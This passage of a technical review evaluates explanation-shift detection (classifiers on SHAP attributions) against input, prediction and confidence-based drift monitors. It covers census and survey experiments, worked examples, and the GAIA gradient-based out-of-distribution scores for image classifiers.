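Later versions replace the separate KS tests with one classifier two-sample test on all the attributions together. As Mougan and colleagues describe it, the procedure has these steps:

1. Train the model f in the usual way.
2. Compute the attribution vector of every case in the held-out reference data.
3. Compute the attribution vector of every new case, using the same model.
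4. Train a second classifier, g, to tell the reference vectors from the new ones, and measure its AUC on vectors it hasn't trained on.
5. If the AUC is clearly above 0.5, examine g to see which features' attributions have changed.

None of these steps requires labels for the new cases. Step 2 uses held-out data because the model may have overfitted to its training cases, which could make its attributions differ between training and new cases even without a shift.

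In their census experiments, Mougan and colleagues compare the AUC on new data with the AUCs that g reaches on held-out data from the original distribution. They don't set a fixed AUC as the alarm threshold. An owner would have to make the same comparison with batches of the size she expects in use, because small batches make false alarms more likely, as Singh found for a classifier on the inputs.

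In step 5, the classifier g is usually a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the attributions. A feature whose weight is far from zero helps to separate the new vectors from the old ones. Mougan and colleagues checked this on artificial data with three features, where only the correlation between the first two had changed. As expected, the weights of those two differed from zero and the weight of the third was close to zero.

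This account of which features moved is the detector's main advantage over a test on predictions, which only shows that something has changed. A KS test on each input also identifies the features that have changed, although it doesn't show whether the model uses them. Mougan and colleagues' claim that none of the competing methods offers such an account is therefore too strong.

### Response to shifts of known size

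The journal article and Mougan Navarro's thesis report the same main experiments with the same figures. Each experiment increases a shift in steps to test whether a detector's output also increases.

In the first experiment, a boosted-tree model, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, predicts $Y = X_1 X_2 + X_3$ from three normally distributed features. The first two features are uncorrelated in the training data, and their correlation rises from 0 to 1 in the new data. A logistic regression serves as g.

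The second experiment uses census income data. The model is trained on people recorded as White, and the new data contain a growing share of people from a group absent from the training data, such as Black or Asian respondents. Race is not a feature, so the new group can only show up through features such as occupation or education. Mougan Navarro ran this experiment with both logistic regression and boosted trees as the income model.

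The table shows the Pearson correlation between each detector's output and the size of the shift. The size of the shift is measured by how correlated the features are in the first experiment, and by the share of the unseen group in the second. A Pearson correlation of 1 means that the output rises in a straight line as the shift grows. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance the values in one sample have to move to turn it into the other.

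| Detector | Changing correlation | Unseen group, logistic regression | Unseen group, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation shift | 0.99 | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 0.98 ± 0.01 |
| Predictions, Wasserstein distance | 0.97 | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.98 ± 0.01 |
| Predictions, classifier | 0.96 | 0.67 ± 0.13 | 0.96 ± 0.02 |
| Predictions, KS test | 0.70 | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 0.96 ± 0.01 |
| Feature ranking (NDCG) | 0.52 | 0.37 ± 0.25 | 0.81 ± 0.10 |
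| Uncertainty estimate | 0.26 | 0.73 ± 0.10 | 0.74 ± 0.12 |
| Inputs, classifier | 0.18 | 0.95 ± 0.03 | 0.95 ± 0.03 |
| Inputs, KS test | 0.01 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.99 ± 0.01 |

Explanation shift is the only detector that reaches 0.98 in every column, but the Wasserstein distance between predictions comes within 0.03 of it each time and doesn't need attributions. The figures for the changing correlation have no error margins, so the difference between 0.99 and 0.97 may be due to chance.

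The KS test on the inputs scores 0.01 in the first experiment because it tests each feature separately and so misses a change in correlation. It scores 0.99 in the second because people from a new group tend to have different jobs, ages and working hours. The input classifier scores 0.18 largely because it uses logistic regression, which can't detect a change in correlation from the raw features.

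So for the unseen group, the simplest test in the table does at least as well as explanation shift. Mougan and colleagues discuss this result inconsistently. They claim that explanation shift detects such shifts better than the best baselines, then describe the difference from the KS test as statistically insignificant.

NDCG does worst on the unseen group when the model is a logistic regression. Mougan and colleagues repeated the comparison on three more census tasks (predicting employment, commuting time and whether a young adult has moved house), with Black respondents as the unseen group. NDCG tended to level off once the group made up 20% to 40% of the data, while the explanation shift detector's AUC kept rising.

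Pearson correlation is an odd way to rank detectors, because it measures how closely a detector's output follows a straight line, regardless of how steep that line is. An AUC that rose from 0.500 to 0.501 in equal steps would score 1. Suppose instead that a detector's output jumped to its maximum at the smallest shift and stayed there. With eleven equally spaced steps, including one without shift, it would score only 0.50, although most owners would prefer it. Mougan and colleagues also plot the AUCs for the first experiment, where the classifier on attributions responds more strongly than the classifiers on inputs or predictions. These plots are better evidence of sensitivity than the gap between correlations of 0.99 and 0.96.

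These figures also don't measure whether a detector responds to errors. The census survey records income, so the study could have compared each AUC with the model's error rate on the unseen group, but the results for this experiment don't include error rates. *Unsupervised Model Monitoring through Explanation Shift*, the University of Stuttgart's summary of the project, gives the motivation as too many false positives and negatives from tests on inputs and predictions. Confirming that explanation shift produces fewer would require deciding which batches deserve an alarm and counting each detector's mistakes. The correlations in the table can't confirm it because they don't distinguish a harmless shift from a harmful one of the same size.

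### The missing comparison with confidence scores

The baselines don't include the MSP, the energy score or deep ensembles. Mougan and colleagues mention the first two among methods developed for neural networks on images and text, and note that many such methods don't transfer directly to other kinds of model. The MSP couldn't be computed in the first experiment, because the model predicts a number rather than a class.

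The obstacle is smaller in the census experiment. An income model gives each person a probability p of earning above $50,000, and its MSP is the larger of p and 1 − p. The KS test that Mougan and colleagues apply to the predictions could also be used to compare the MSP's distributions on reference and new data. The three tests on predictions are the closest substitute, since they use p itself. But their results may differ from those of a test on the MSP, because the MSP is the same for a confident "above" and an equally confident "below".

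The uncertainty estimate in the table is closer to an ensemble. It works with any type of model and uses the bootstrap, which draws random resamples of the data to measure how much the results vary. Its scores of 0.26, 0.73 and 0.74 are among the weakest in the table. They are weak evidence about deep ensembles, because the members of a deep ensemble don't train on resamples.

Attributions therefore did slightly better than predictions in these experiments, but the results don't show that attributions outperform the confidence scores that owners of neural networks would normally use.

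### Census data from other states

The most realistic test in Mougan Navarro's thesis uses naturally occurring shifts. A boosted-tree model learns to predict income from 2014 California census records. It is then applied to 2018 records from California, New York, Texas, Hawaii, Kansas, Minnesota and Puerto Rico. For each place, a separate logistic regression is trained to distinguish the model's feature attributions on the 2018 records from those on held-out 2014 California records.

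The attributions for California in 2018 were the hardest to tell apart from the reference data, and those for Puerto Rico were the easiest. This order is plausible because the California comparison involves only a gap of four years. In a related test with linear models, the AUC for Puerto Rico was 0.74 for income, 0.75 for employment, 0.69 for moving house and 0.79 for commuting time.

To find the features responsible, Mougan Navarro trained the detector 1,000 times on random samples of the Californian data and 1,000 times on samples from each of the other places. For each feature, the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of weights measures how much its role in the detector has changed. In the income model, place of birth had the largest distance in Kansas (1.1), Puerto Rico (0.81), Hawaii (0.72) and Minnesota (0.68). Working hours had the largest distance in Texas (0.19), and education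 had the largest in New York (0.17). For California in 2018, no feature reached 0.1.

The detector shows that the income model responds to the obvious difference in place of birth between people in Kansas and people in California. The model's owner could then check whether place of birth is a sensible feature to use outside California, or retrain the model without it. She still wouldn't know whether the model's predictions for Kansas had become less accurate.

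Mougan and colleagues also argue that the explanation depends on both the model and the data, because different features stand out when the same states are used in a different prediction task. For Puerto Rico, the most important feature is place of birth in the income task but citizenship in the tasks on employment and moving house. This is partly because the income model has no citizenship feature. Race allows a fairer comparison because all four models use it. For Kansas, race changed more than any other feature in the commuting model but only third most in the employment model. This supports their argument, though the tasks also cover people of different ages.

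The commuting results differ between versions of the paper. In the 2023 version, Mougan and colleagues found the greatest explanation shift in Puerto Rico and named citizenship as the main cause. In the journal version, the text has Kansas instead and lists place of birth among the features responsible. But the journal version's chart doesn't include place of birth, and its largest value is for citizenship in Puerto Rico. This matches the 2023 version, so the journal text is probably wrong.

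A further test used the 2019 Stack Overflow survey of software developers, which has over 70,000 responses from more than 180 countries. The task was to predict annual pay from more than 100 features. The models were trained on American respondents and then given data with a growing share of people from Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Canada or France. The AUC differed between countries, and between boosted trees and a logistic regression trained on the same data.

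### Dependence on the model and the detector

A test on the inputs gives the same result whichever model is in use, but explanation shift also depends on the model. To measure how much, Mougan Navarro combined seven kinds of income model with six kinds of detector, using the same data each time. Asian respondents were the unseen group and made up half of the new data. The table shows the AUC for some of the combinations.

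| Detector g | Boosted-tree model | Logistic-regression model | Ridge model | Random-forest model | Decision-tree model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.583 | 0.619 | 0.586 | 0.558 | 0.522 |
| Logistic regression | 0.605 | 0.609 | 0.625 | 0.578 | 0.551 |
| Random forest | 0.586 | 0.607 | 0.612 | 0.566 | 0.537 |
| Decision tree | 0.546 | 0.560 | 0.569 | 0.543 | 0.520 |

(Ridge is a linear model with a penalty on large weights, and a random forest averages many decision trees.)

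The design limits all these values to 0.75, even for a detector that recognizes every member of the unseen group, because half of the new data come from the population the model already knows and g can only guess on that half. An AUC of 0.605 on the whole batch therefore corresponds to about 0.71 on the unseen group alone.

The same change in the data gives an AUC anywhere from 0.520 to 0.625, depending on the model and the detector. With an alarm threshold of 0.6, only 12 of the 42 combinations would raise an alarm. This spread matters to a model's owner because she can't simply reuse one model's threshold for another, and has to recalibrate the monitor when she replaces her model.

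Some of this dependence is desirable. Mougan Navarro varied the complexity of the income model and found that the shift had no noticeable effect on decision trees with a depth of one or two. A tree of depth one uses a single feature, so changes in the other features don't affect its predictions and there is nothing to report. The AUC rose as the models became more complex. But the AUC also depends on how good the detector is, so a lower AUC doesn't prove that a model is less affected. For the same boosted-tree model and data in the table, the logistic-regression detector gives an AUC of 0.605 and the decision-tree detector gives 0.546.

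Logistic regression did better than the more flexible boosted-tree detector on most of the seven models, perhaps because it has fewer parameters to fit. However, because it relies on a weighted sum of the attributions, it can miss a shift in which a feature's attributions spread out in both directions but keep the same average. A tree can detect such a shift by separating the extreme values from the middle. When Mougan and colleagues tested tree-based detectors on the boosted-tree model with data from Puerto Rico, the detectors kept improving as they became more complex. With a linear income model, they soon stopped improving. An owner of a complex model therefore has reason to try both kinds of detector.

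### The cost of computing attributions

The MSP can be read directly from each prediction, but attributions need an explainer. The formula for Shapley values sums over all subsets of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each additional feature. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, and 25 have more than 33 million. TreeSHAP, part of the SHAP software, uses the structure of the trees to avoid going through every subset. Mougan and colleagues worked with around a million cases and 20 to 25 features, on a server with four virtual processors and 32 GB of memory.

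They also tried LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the original model's outputs on nearby inputs. In two experiments, one with a changing correlation and one with Asian respondents as the unseen group, LIME attributions revealed the shift about as well as SHAP attributions did, so the method doesn't require Shapley values. But LIME's attributions depend on which inputs count as nearby, and two almost identical inputs can get quite different attributions. This instability could cause false alarms in a monitor or hide a real change.

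LIME was also far slower than TreeSHAP in timed runs with 100 to 5,000 cases and with 5 to 25 features, and the gap widened as either number grew. LIME has to fit a new linear model for every case, and monitoring requires attributions for whole batches. Explaining only a few of the features would save time, but the detector would miss any change in the attributions of the others.

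## What each signal can register in principle

The way a detector computes its signal determines which shifts it can register at all, while experiments measure its response to particular shifts. For example, a detector that compares predictions cannot register a change that leaves every prediction the same, however much data it has. Attributions and each confidence score also have limits that can be worked out this way.

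### Inputs, attributions and predictions

The argument's first premise is that a case's attributions depend only on its input, the model and the explainer, and that the model and explainer stay fixed after deployment. The second is efficiency, which means that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

By the first premise, two batches with the same distribution of inputs have the same distribution of attributions, so an explanation shift implies an input shift. By the second, anyone who has the attributions can recover the prediction by adding them up and adding the average prediction. Two batches with the same distribution of attributions therefore have the same distribution of predictions, so a prediction shift implies an explanation shift:

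$$\text{prediction shift} \Rightarrow \text{explanation shift} \Rightarrow \text{input shift}$$

Neither implication holds in reverse. Mougan and colleagues prove the first only for pairs of cases, but it also holds for whole batches because efficiency makes the prediction a function of the attributions.

*ShapShift* (2026) starts with a change in a fixed model's average prediction and divides it among changes in the inputs. For a single decision tree, it can trace the whole change to shifts in the share of cases that take each branch.

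The same ordering applies to how well a detector can do. If a detector on attributions reaches an AUC of 0.8, a detector on inputs can match it by computing the attributions and applying the same rule. The best possible input detector is therefore at least as good as the best possible attribution detector, which is at least as good as the best possible prediction detector. This is a case of the data processing inequality, the result in information theory that processing data cannot add information about where they came from.

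Mougan and colleagues claim that explanation shift is more sensitive than tests on the inputs. Given the ordering, this can be true only of particular detectors with limited data. A KS test compares one feature at a time, a logistic regression uses only a weighted sum, and a flexible classifier needs many cases. Attributions can help such detectors by removing changes that don't affect the model and by putting the remaining changes into a form that is easier for a simple detector to pick up.

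The ordering also explains why none of these signals can register a pure concept shift. In the toy income model, falling graduate wages raise the error but don't change the inputs, so the attributions and predictions don't change either.

Mougan and colleagues accept this limit and show that attributions can reveal a concept shift once new labels are available. They drew two independent features from a normal distribution with mean 1. The target was $X_1^2 X_2$ in the old data and $X_1 X_2^2$ in the new data, and they trained a separate model on each. The two models' predictions had the same distribution, but their attributions did not. However, an owner with enough new labels to train a second model can measure the first model's error directly on those labels.

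### Changes that the model ignores

To test whether attributions filter out irrelevant changes, Mougan and colleagues trained a boosted-tree model on three independent, normally distributed features. The target was the product of the first two features, plus noise, so the third was irrelevant. They then added 1 to the third feature in the new data. With 50,000 cases in each sample, KS tests detected the change in the input but found no change in the attributions or the predictions.

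A tree-based model is also insensitive to some changes in the features it does use. If it never splits between incomes of $41,000 and $44,000, changing an applicant's income from one to the other changes neither the prediction nor the attributions.

Attributions have an advantage over inputs because they filter out changes in useless features, but predictions filter out the same changes. In summarizing their examples, Mougan and colleagues say that tests on predictions handle both the useless feature and a changed correlation. The only shortcoming they list is that these tests can't identify the features responsible.

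The filter also works perfectly only if the attribution is exactly zero. In the derivation for a linear model, Mougan Navarro sets the unused feature's weight to zero, but a regression fitted to a finite sample would usually give it a small weight, such as 0.001. The feature's attribution is then 0.001 times its distance from the mean, which is the input on a smaller scale. A KS test depends only on the order of the values, so it detects the shift in this attribution as easily as in the input, even though adding 1 to the feature changes the prediction by only 0.001.

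Tree-based detectors have the same weakness, because a split can fall between two values however close they are. Logistic regression is less affected if it penalises large weights, as scikit-learn's does by default, because using such small attributions would require a very large weight.

Another condition is that the explainer assigns zero attribution to features the model does not use, and observational Shapley values can violate it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) showed this in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* with data from a US health survey of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They then computed attributions for these four features and for body mass index, which the model did not use. Interventional Shapley values gave body mass index zero attribution, but observational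 Shapley values gave it some because it correlates with the other features. A change in body mass index alone could therefore shift the observational attributions, even though the model never receives that feature.

Chen and colleagues recommend the interventional version for questions about a model and the observational version for questions about the process that generated the data. To test the first recommendation, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and set each applicant's features to their averages one at a time, starting with the feature with the highest Shapley value. The predicted risk fell much faster when they ordered the features by interventional values than by observational ones. Since a monitor is meant to track the model, this favours the interventional version. However, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice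 as controversial.

### Why the background must stay fixed

An explainer computes Shapley values by using background data to estimate what the model would predict if some features were unknown. The first premise requires the same background data for the reference cases and the new ones, but one of Mougan and colleagues' examples uses different background data for the two.

The example uses a linear model, $f = \gamma + a x_1 + b x_2$. The two features are independent in the reference data and have a correlation of ρ in the new data, but each feature's own distribution stays the same. With a fixed interventional background, the attribution of the first feature is

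$$S_1 = a(x_1 - \mu_1),$$

where $\mu_1$ is the feature's average in the background data. Chen and colleagues show that this formula holds whether or not the features are correlated. Since the distribution of $x_1$ hasn't changed, neither has the distribution of $S_1$, and the same is true of $S_2$. KS tests on the separate attributions find nothing, just like KS tests on the inputs.

Mougan and colleagues conclude instead that the distribution of each attribution changes. They get this result by using observational Shapley values and recomputing the expectations for the new cases with the new correlation. If both features have mean 0 and variance 1, the new attribution is

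$$S_1 = \left(a + \tfrac{b\rho}{2}\right)x_1 - \tfrac{a\rho}{2}\,x_2.$$

This attribution does differ from the old one, although some intermediate formulas in the derivation have errors. The first feature gets extra credit because its value now carries information about the second. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) treats this kind of credit as an indirect effect and shows that it vanishes when the explainer ignores the dependence between features.

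With a = b = 1 and ρ = 0.2, the variance of $S_1$ rises from 1 to about 1.18, which a KS test on 50,000 cases per sample would easily detect. But this change comes entirely from recomputing the explainer. If the expectations still come from the reference data, where ρ is zero, the formula reduces to $a x_1$ and the variance stays at 1.

A test on the predictions would also detect this shift, because their variance rises from 2 to 2.4. The joint distribution of the two attributions changes too, so this is consistent with the ordering. But an owner who tests attributions one at a time can miss a shift that a simple test on predictions catches. The logistic-regression detector also misses this shift, because the average attributions stay the same.

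Recomputing the background can also hide a shift. Suppose a linear model uses income and every applicant's income rises by $5,000. The predictions change, but attributions measured from the new average income have the same distribution as before, so a prediction shift no longer implies an explanation shift.

Recomputing the background from the new cases can also cause false alarms. Suppose a linear model gives a weight of 1 to a feature that is either 0 or 1, and exactly half of the reference cases have a 1. The attributions are 0.500 for cases with a 1 and −0.500 for cases with a 0. If 50.3% of the new cases have a 1 by chance, the recomputed background changes these attributions to 0.497 and −0.503. A decision tree can then separate the two batches perfectly (AUC of 1), although they differ only by sampling noise.

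Most of Mougan and colleagues' experiments avoid these problems. For tree-based models, they used the version of TreeSHAP that takes its background from the count of training cases on each branch. The model stores these counts, and they don't change after training. Owners of other kinds of model have to save a background sample before deployment and use it for every batch.

### Where the extra sensitivity comes from

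With a fixed background, attributions cannot carry more information than the inputs, yet they were better than the inputs for detecting shift in Mougan and colleagues' experiment with a changing correlation. The model was trained to predict $x_1 x_2 + x_3$, and we can calculate the attributions exactly for a model that has learned this formula.

All three features are independent in the reference data, with mean 0 and variance 1. If only $x_1$ is known, the expected product is zero, because $x_2$ averages zero. The same is true if only $x_2$ is known. The product enters the prediction only when both are known, so the two features share it equally:

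$$S_1 = S_2 = \frac{x_1 x_2}{2}, \qquad S_3 = x_3.$$

Suppose the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ rises from 0 to r. The average of $x_1 x_2$ also rises from 0 to r, so the averages of $S_1$ and $S_2$ rise to r/2. Each has a standard deviation of 1/2 in the reference data, so a correlation of 0.2 moves its average by 0.2 standard deviations. A logistic regression on $S_1$ and $S_2$ can detect this change, but one on the raw inputs cannot, because their averages all stay at zero.

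The average prediction also rises by r, but the predictions vary more because they include $x_3$. Their standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$, so the same correlation moves their average by only 0.14 standard deviations. A test for a difference in means would need about twice as many cases to detect the shift in the predictions as it would to detect the shift in $S_1$.

Attributions therefore make the shift easier to detect than the inputs do, because they already contain the product that reveals the correlation. They also make it easier to detect than the predictions do, because they keep the unrelated variation in $x_3$ separate.

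Mougan and colleagues explain the gain differently. In the 2023 version of the paper, they point out that attributions have more dimensions than the prediction and, unlike the inputs, reflect the model's behaviour. The point about the inputs is right, but extra dimensions help only if they separate the shift from other variation. If the model is just $x_1 x_2$, each attribution is half the prediction, so a KS test gives the same result on either. They used this model in their KS-test example with 50,000 pairs of features, but compared the attributions only with the inputs. A test on the predictions should have done about as well as the test on the attributions.

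The advantage of attributions over the inputs also depends on the detector. An owner who suspects a change in correlation could add the product $x_1 x_2$ to the inputs, and a logistic regression would then detect the shift without attributions. With attributions, she doesn't have to guess which of many possible products to add, but this works only for combinations that the model has learned. If the model were $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, the attributions would equal the inputs, and a logistic regression could not detect the new correlation from either.

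### Which confidence scores follow from attributions

For a two-class model with a single score, the MSP and the energy score both depend only on the predicted probability. Attributions that add up to the prediction therefore determine both, so any change in the distribution of either confidence score also changes the distribution of attributions. An ideal detector using attributions can detect every shift that is detectable from these scores.

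This requires the attributions to add up exactly. Shapley values do so when computed exactly. LIME's may not, because LIME only approximates the model, and the approximation error could hide a small change in confidence.

With more than two classes, the result also depends on which outputs the owner explains. Suppose two inputs have class scores of (4, 2, 1) and (4, 3, 3), and she explains only the score of the leading class. That score is 4 in both cases, and its attributions can be identical if the inputs differ only in a feature that affects only the other two scores. But the MSP and the energy score both differ, so confidence can register a shift that doesn't appear in the attributions.

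Explaining every class score solves the problem because the attributions then determine all the scores, which determine both the MSP and the energy. Explaining every class probability is enough for the MSP but not for the energy, since the softmax discards the overall level of the scores. Explaining every class also makes the attribution vector longer, so the detector is harder to train on small batches. A model with 20 features and ten classes needs 200 attributions per case.

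Ensemble disagreement is different because it depends on models other than the one being explained. Suppose two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always equal in the training data, both 1 or both −1. One member of a two-model ensemble computes its log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability) as $3x_1$, and the other as $3x_2$. They agree on every training case. In the new data, each feature is still 1 half the time, but the two are independent.

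The first member uses only $x_1$, so the distribution of its attributions does not change. An owner who deploys and explains this member alone would see no explanation shift. But on half of the new cases the two members give opposite predictions, with probabilities of 0.953 and 0.047, and the disagreement term on those cases rises from 0 to 0.50. The deployed model is as accurate as before if the labels still follow $x_1$, but it is wrong half the time if they follow $x_2$.

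Ensembles can therefore detect some shifts that one model's attributions cannot. Explaining both members and comparing their attributions jointly would also reveal these shifts, but the owner would need the ensemble and a second set of explanations.

### Same predictions, different features

Attributions have a clear advantage over the MSP and energy when a model's predictions stay the same but the features' contributions to them change. Mougan and colleagues give the example of a model that computes $x_1 + x_2$. In the training data, $x_1$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and $x_2$ between 1 and 2. In the new data, the two ranges are swapped.

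The predictions have the same distribution before and after the swap. It is triangular, running from 1 to 3 with a peak at 2, though Mougan and colleagues describe it as uniform. About 75% of predictions lie between 1.5 and 2.5, compared with 50% for a uniform distribution. The mistake doesn't affect their argument, because the swap still leaves the distribution unchanged.

With a fixed background, the attribution of $x_1$ is $x_1 - 0.5$. It lies between −0.5 and 0.5 on the reference data and between 0.5 and 1.5 on the new data. The ranges don't overlap, so a detector that uses the attributions reaches an AUC of 1, while no test that uses the predictions can do better than chance.

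This example needs a fixed background. If the explainer used the new averages, the attributions would again lie between −0.5 and 0.5 and would not show the shift. The linear model example with the changed correlation needs a recomputed background, so no single way of handling the background makes both examples work as Mougan and colleagues describe.

The shift is also harmless, because the target in the new data is still $x_1 + x_2$ plus the same noise. The model is as accurate as before, so even an alarm with an AUC of 1 would be false for an owner who cares only about harmful shift.

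A second example uses a classifier, so attributions can be compared directly with confidence scores. A lender's model predicts that the log-odds of repayment are $x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ summarises an applicant's credit history and $x_2$ summarises their bank balance. In the training data, 90% of applicants have a credit history, with $x_1$ equal to 3 or −3 equally often and $x_2$ equal to 0. For the other 10%, $x_1$ is 0 and $x_2$ is 3 or −3. Applicants always repay if their nonzero value is positive and default if it is negative.

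The lender then enters a market where nobody has a credit history. Every applicant has $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2$ equal to 3 or −3, again equally often. The log-odds are still 3 or −3, so the MSP is still 0.953 for every applicant. The distribution of energy scores also stays the same. If the lender has an ensemble whose members all learned a weight of 1 for both features, their predictions are still identical.

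The attributions of the log-odds are $S_1 = x_1$ and $S_2 = x_2$, because both features average zero in the reference data. In the new market, all the attribution has moved from the first feature to the second. A detector that takes the absolute values of the attributions can give a high score to applicants whose attribution is on $x_2$. Each new applicant then scores higher than the 90% of reference applicants with a credit history and ties with the other 10%. Since a tie counts as half, the AUC is 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95.

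Here, a logistic regression on the signed attributions, which Mougan and colleagues usually use, gets an AUC of about 0.5 because both averages stay at zero, but a decision tree could reach 0.95.

The table shows two versions of the new market. In one, a positive bank-balance score still means that the applicant repays. In the other, the score has become unrelated to repayment.

| | Reference data | New market, balance still predicts repayment | New market, balance unrelated to repayment |
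|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| Average energy score | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AUC on absolute attributions | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Attributions detect a shift that all three confidence signals miss, but they give exactly the same alarm in the middle column, where the model works perfectly, as in the last column, where the shift is disastrous.

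The example favours attributions by assuming that the model relies on both features equally. A real model might give less weight to the bank balance, which mattered for only 10% of training cases. If the balance had a weight of 0.5, the log-odds in the new market would be 1.5 or −1.5 and the MSP would drop to 0.818, so a confidence monitor would detect the shift. Members of an ensemble might also learn different weights for a feature that rarely mattered in training, and so disagree on how likely each applicant is to repay.

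Monitoring the inputs would work as well as monitoring the attributions here, because the inputs and attributions are identical. A KS test on $x_1$ gives a gap of 0.45 between the old and new distributions, which is significant even with 100 applicants in each sample. Attributions would have an advantage if the application form also had dozens of questions that the model ignores and the answers to those changed too.

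No detector that uses only the inputs and the fixed model could distinguish the two versions of the new market, because the applicants are the same in both. A detector that also had a few labels could, because if the bank balance has become unrelated to repayment, the model has about a one in a thousand chance of being right about ten applicants in a row.

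## Abnormal attributions on single images

Explanation shift compares two distributions, so it needs a batch. A detector for single images has to find something unusual in one image's attributions. Researchers have built several such detectors for image classifiers and compared them directly with the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and the energy score. The tabular tests did not include this comparison.

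In *GAIA*, Jinggang Chen, Junjie Li and colleagues (2023) started from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. The highlighted region usually covers the object in a photograph of a familiar class. If the class is unfamiliar, the network may be just as confident, but the highlights are often scattered meaninglessly. Chen and colleagues looked for the cause in the gradients behind these maps and used what they found to define two out-of-distribution (OOD) scores, GAIA-Z and GAIA-A.

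### How GAIA scores an image

At each layer, a convolutional network converts the image into a stack of grids called channels. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the value at row i and column j of channel k, and $S_c$ is the score of the predicted class before the softmax, the attribution gradient is

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The gradient is the rate at which the class score changes with that value. If the gradient is 2, raising the value by 0.01 raises the class score by about 0.02.

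Unlike Shapley values, these gradients don't add up to the prediction. The proof that attributions determine the MSP and energy of a two-class model therefore doesn't apply to GAIA, and confidence can change without changing a GAIA score. *HiLRP* (2026), a paper on explaining transformers, also distinguishes methods that decompose a prediction from methods that only rank pixels.

Jinggang Chen and colleagues noticed that far fewer gradients are exactly zero for OOD images, especially in the deeper layers, so GAIA-Z computes the share of non-zero gradients in each channel. In a 4 × 4 grid with 12 zeros, the share is 0.25.

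The GAIA paper explains the pattern with a rule that Shapley values also follow: a feature that contributes nothing should get no credit. On this account, a network that recognizes an object can ignore most features, while an unsure one spreads credit over many. The paper proves that a feature gets no credit if its gradient is zero everywhere, but GAIA-Z checks the gradient at only one point. For example, if a class score is max(0, 1 − z), the gradient at z = 2 is zero, even though raising z from 0 to 2 lowers the score from 1 to 0. The proof also doesn't explain why OOD images have fewer zeros, which remains an observation.

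GAIA-A uses the average gradient of each channel, which a popular saliency method called GradCAM uses as the channel's weight. These averages have more extreme values for OOD images. GAIA-A splits the calculation in two. The inner part measures how strongly the network's last feature map responds to channel k. The output part measures how strongly the log probabilities of all the classes, added together, respond to the last feature map. The value for channel k is

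$$\frac{|\text{average inner gradient}_k|}{\sqrt{|\text{average output gradient}|}}$$

The inner part tends to be larger for OOD images and the output part smaller, so dividing one by the other widens the gap.

Both variants then score the image by taking the square root of the sum of their squared channel values, over all the channels and layers used. Three channels with values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 give a score of 0.7. A higher score means the image is more likely to be OOD. Squaring gives extreme channels more weight. A plain sum did worse, probably because many small values from the early layers outweighed the extreme ones.

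### The original results

Jinggang Chen and colleagues tested GAIA on convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The table shows FPR95, the share of OOD images wrongly accepted, with the AUC in brackets. Each figure is an average over four or five sets of OOD images.

| Training data | Network | MSP | Energy | GAIA-Z | GAIA-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet34 | 50.6% (0.895) | 39.8% (0.922) | 3.3% (0.993) | 12.7% (0.975) |
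| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet40 | 46.3% (0.890) | 40.1% (0.903) | 18.0% (0.967) | 18.8% (0.966) |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet34 | 82.8% (0.743) | 83.3% (0.742) | 29.1% (0.949) | 69.0% (0.864) |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet40 | 81.3% (0.771) | 81.6% (0.771) | 38.6% (0.903) | 36.3% (0.934) |
| ImageNet | BiT-S | 77.0% (0.793) | 71.0% (0.827) | 52.9% (0.869) | 37.4% (0.919) |

(BiT-S is a ResNet that Google trained on ImageNet.)

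Both variants beat both confidence scores in every row, often by a wide margin. On ResNet34 trained on CIFAR-10, the energy score accepted twelve times as many OOD images as GAIA-Z did.

GAIA-Z did worse on some datasets than its averages suggest. On the WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, it accepted 87% of images from TinyImageNet, whose photographs are fairly similar to CIFAR's, while the energy score accepted 77%. On ImageNet, it accepted only 11% of texture images, but it accepted 65% of the nature photographs from iNaturalist, slightly more than the MSP's 64%.

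GAIA's user has to choose a variant and a set of layers, although Jinggang Chen and colleagues present it as a method without parameters to adjust. The best choice differs between benchmarks. On CIFAR-10, GAIA-Z did best with all the layers. On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues used only the last of the network's four blocks, and using all four would have raised GAIA-A's FPR95 from 37% to 42%.

### Overlap with confidence

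GAIA-A is not independent of confidence. Its output part starts from the sum of the log probabilities. With C classes and class scores $f_1, \dots, f_C$, this sum is

$$\sum_c \log p_c = \sum_c f_c - C \log \sum_c e^{f_c},$$

and its derivative with respect to $f_j$ is $1 - C p_j$. If a ten-class network gives every class a probability of 0.1, all ten derivatives are zero. If it is certain of one class, the derivative is −9 for that class and 1 for each of the others. In a ResNet, the output part is just these derivatives multiplied by the fixed weights of the last layer. It therefore depends only on the softmax probabilities, and shrinks to zero as they become equal. Dividing by it raises the OOD score of images the network is unsure about, which is what an MSP detector does too.

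Jinggang Chen and colleagues also tested the parts of GAIA-A separately on ImageNet, which shows how much each contributes:

| Score | FPR95 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 77.0% | 0.793 |
| Energy | 71.0% | 0.827 |
| Gradients of the predicted class's score | 71.0% | 0.781 |
| Output part of GAIA-A | 67.0% | 0.845 |
| Inner part of GAIA-A | 56.7% | 0.846 |
| GAIA-A | 37.4% | 0.919 |

The third row is the closest to an ordinary attribution because it uses only the gradients that explain the network's prediction. On this benchmark, explaining the prediction this way and looking for abnormal channel averages gave a lower AUC than either confidence score.

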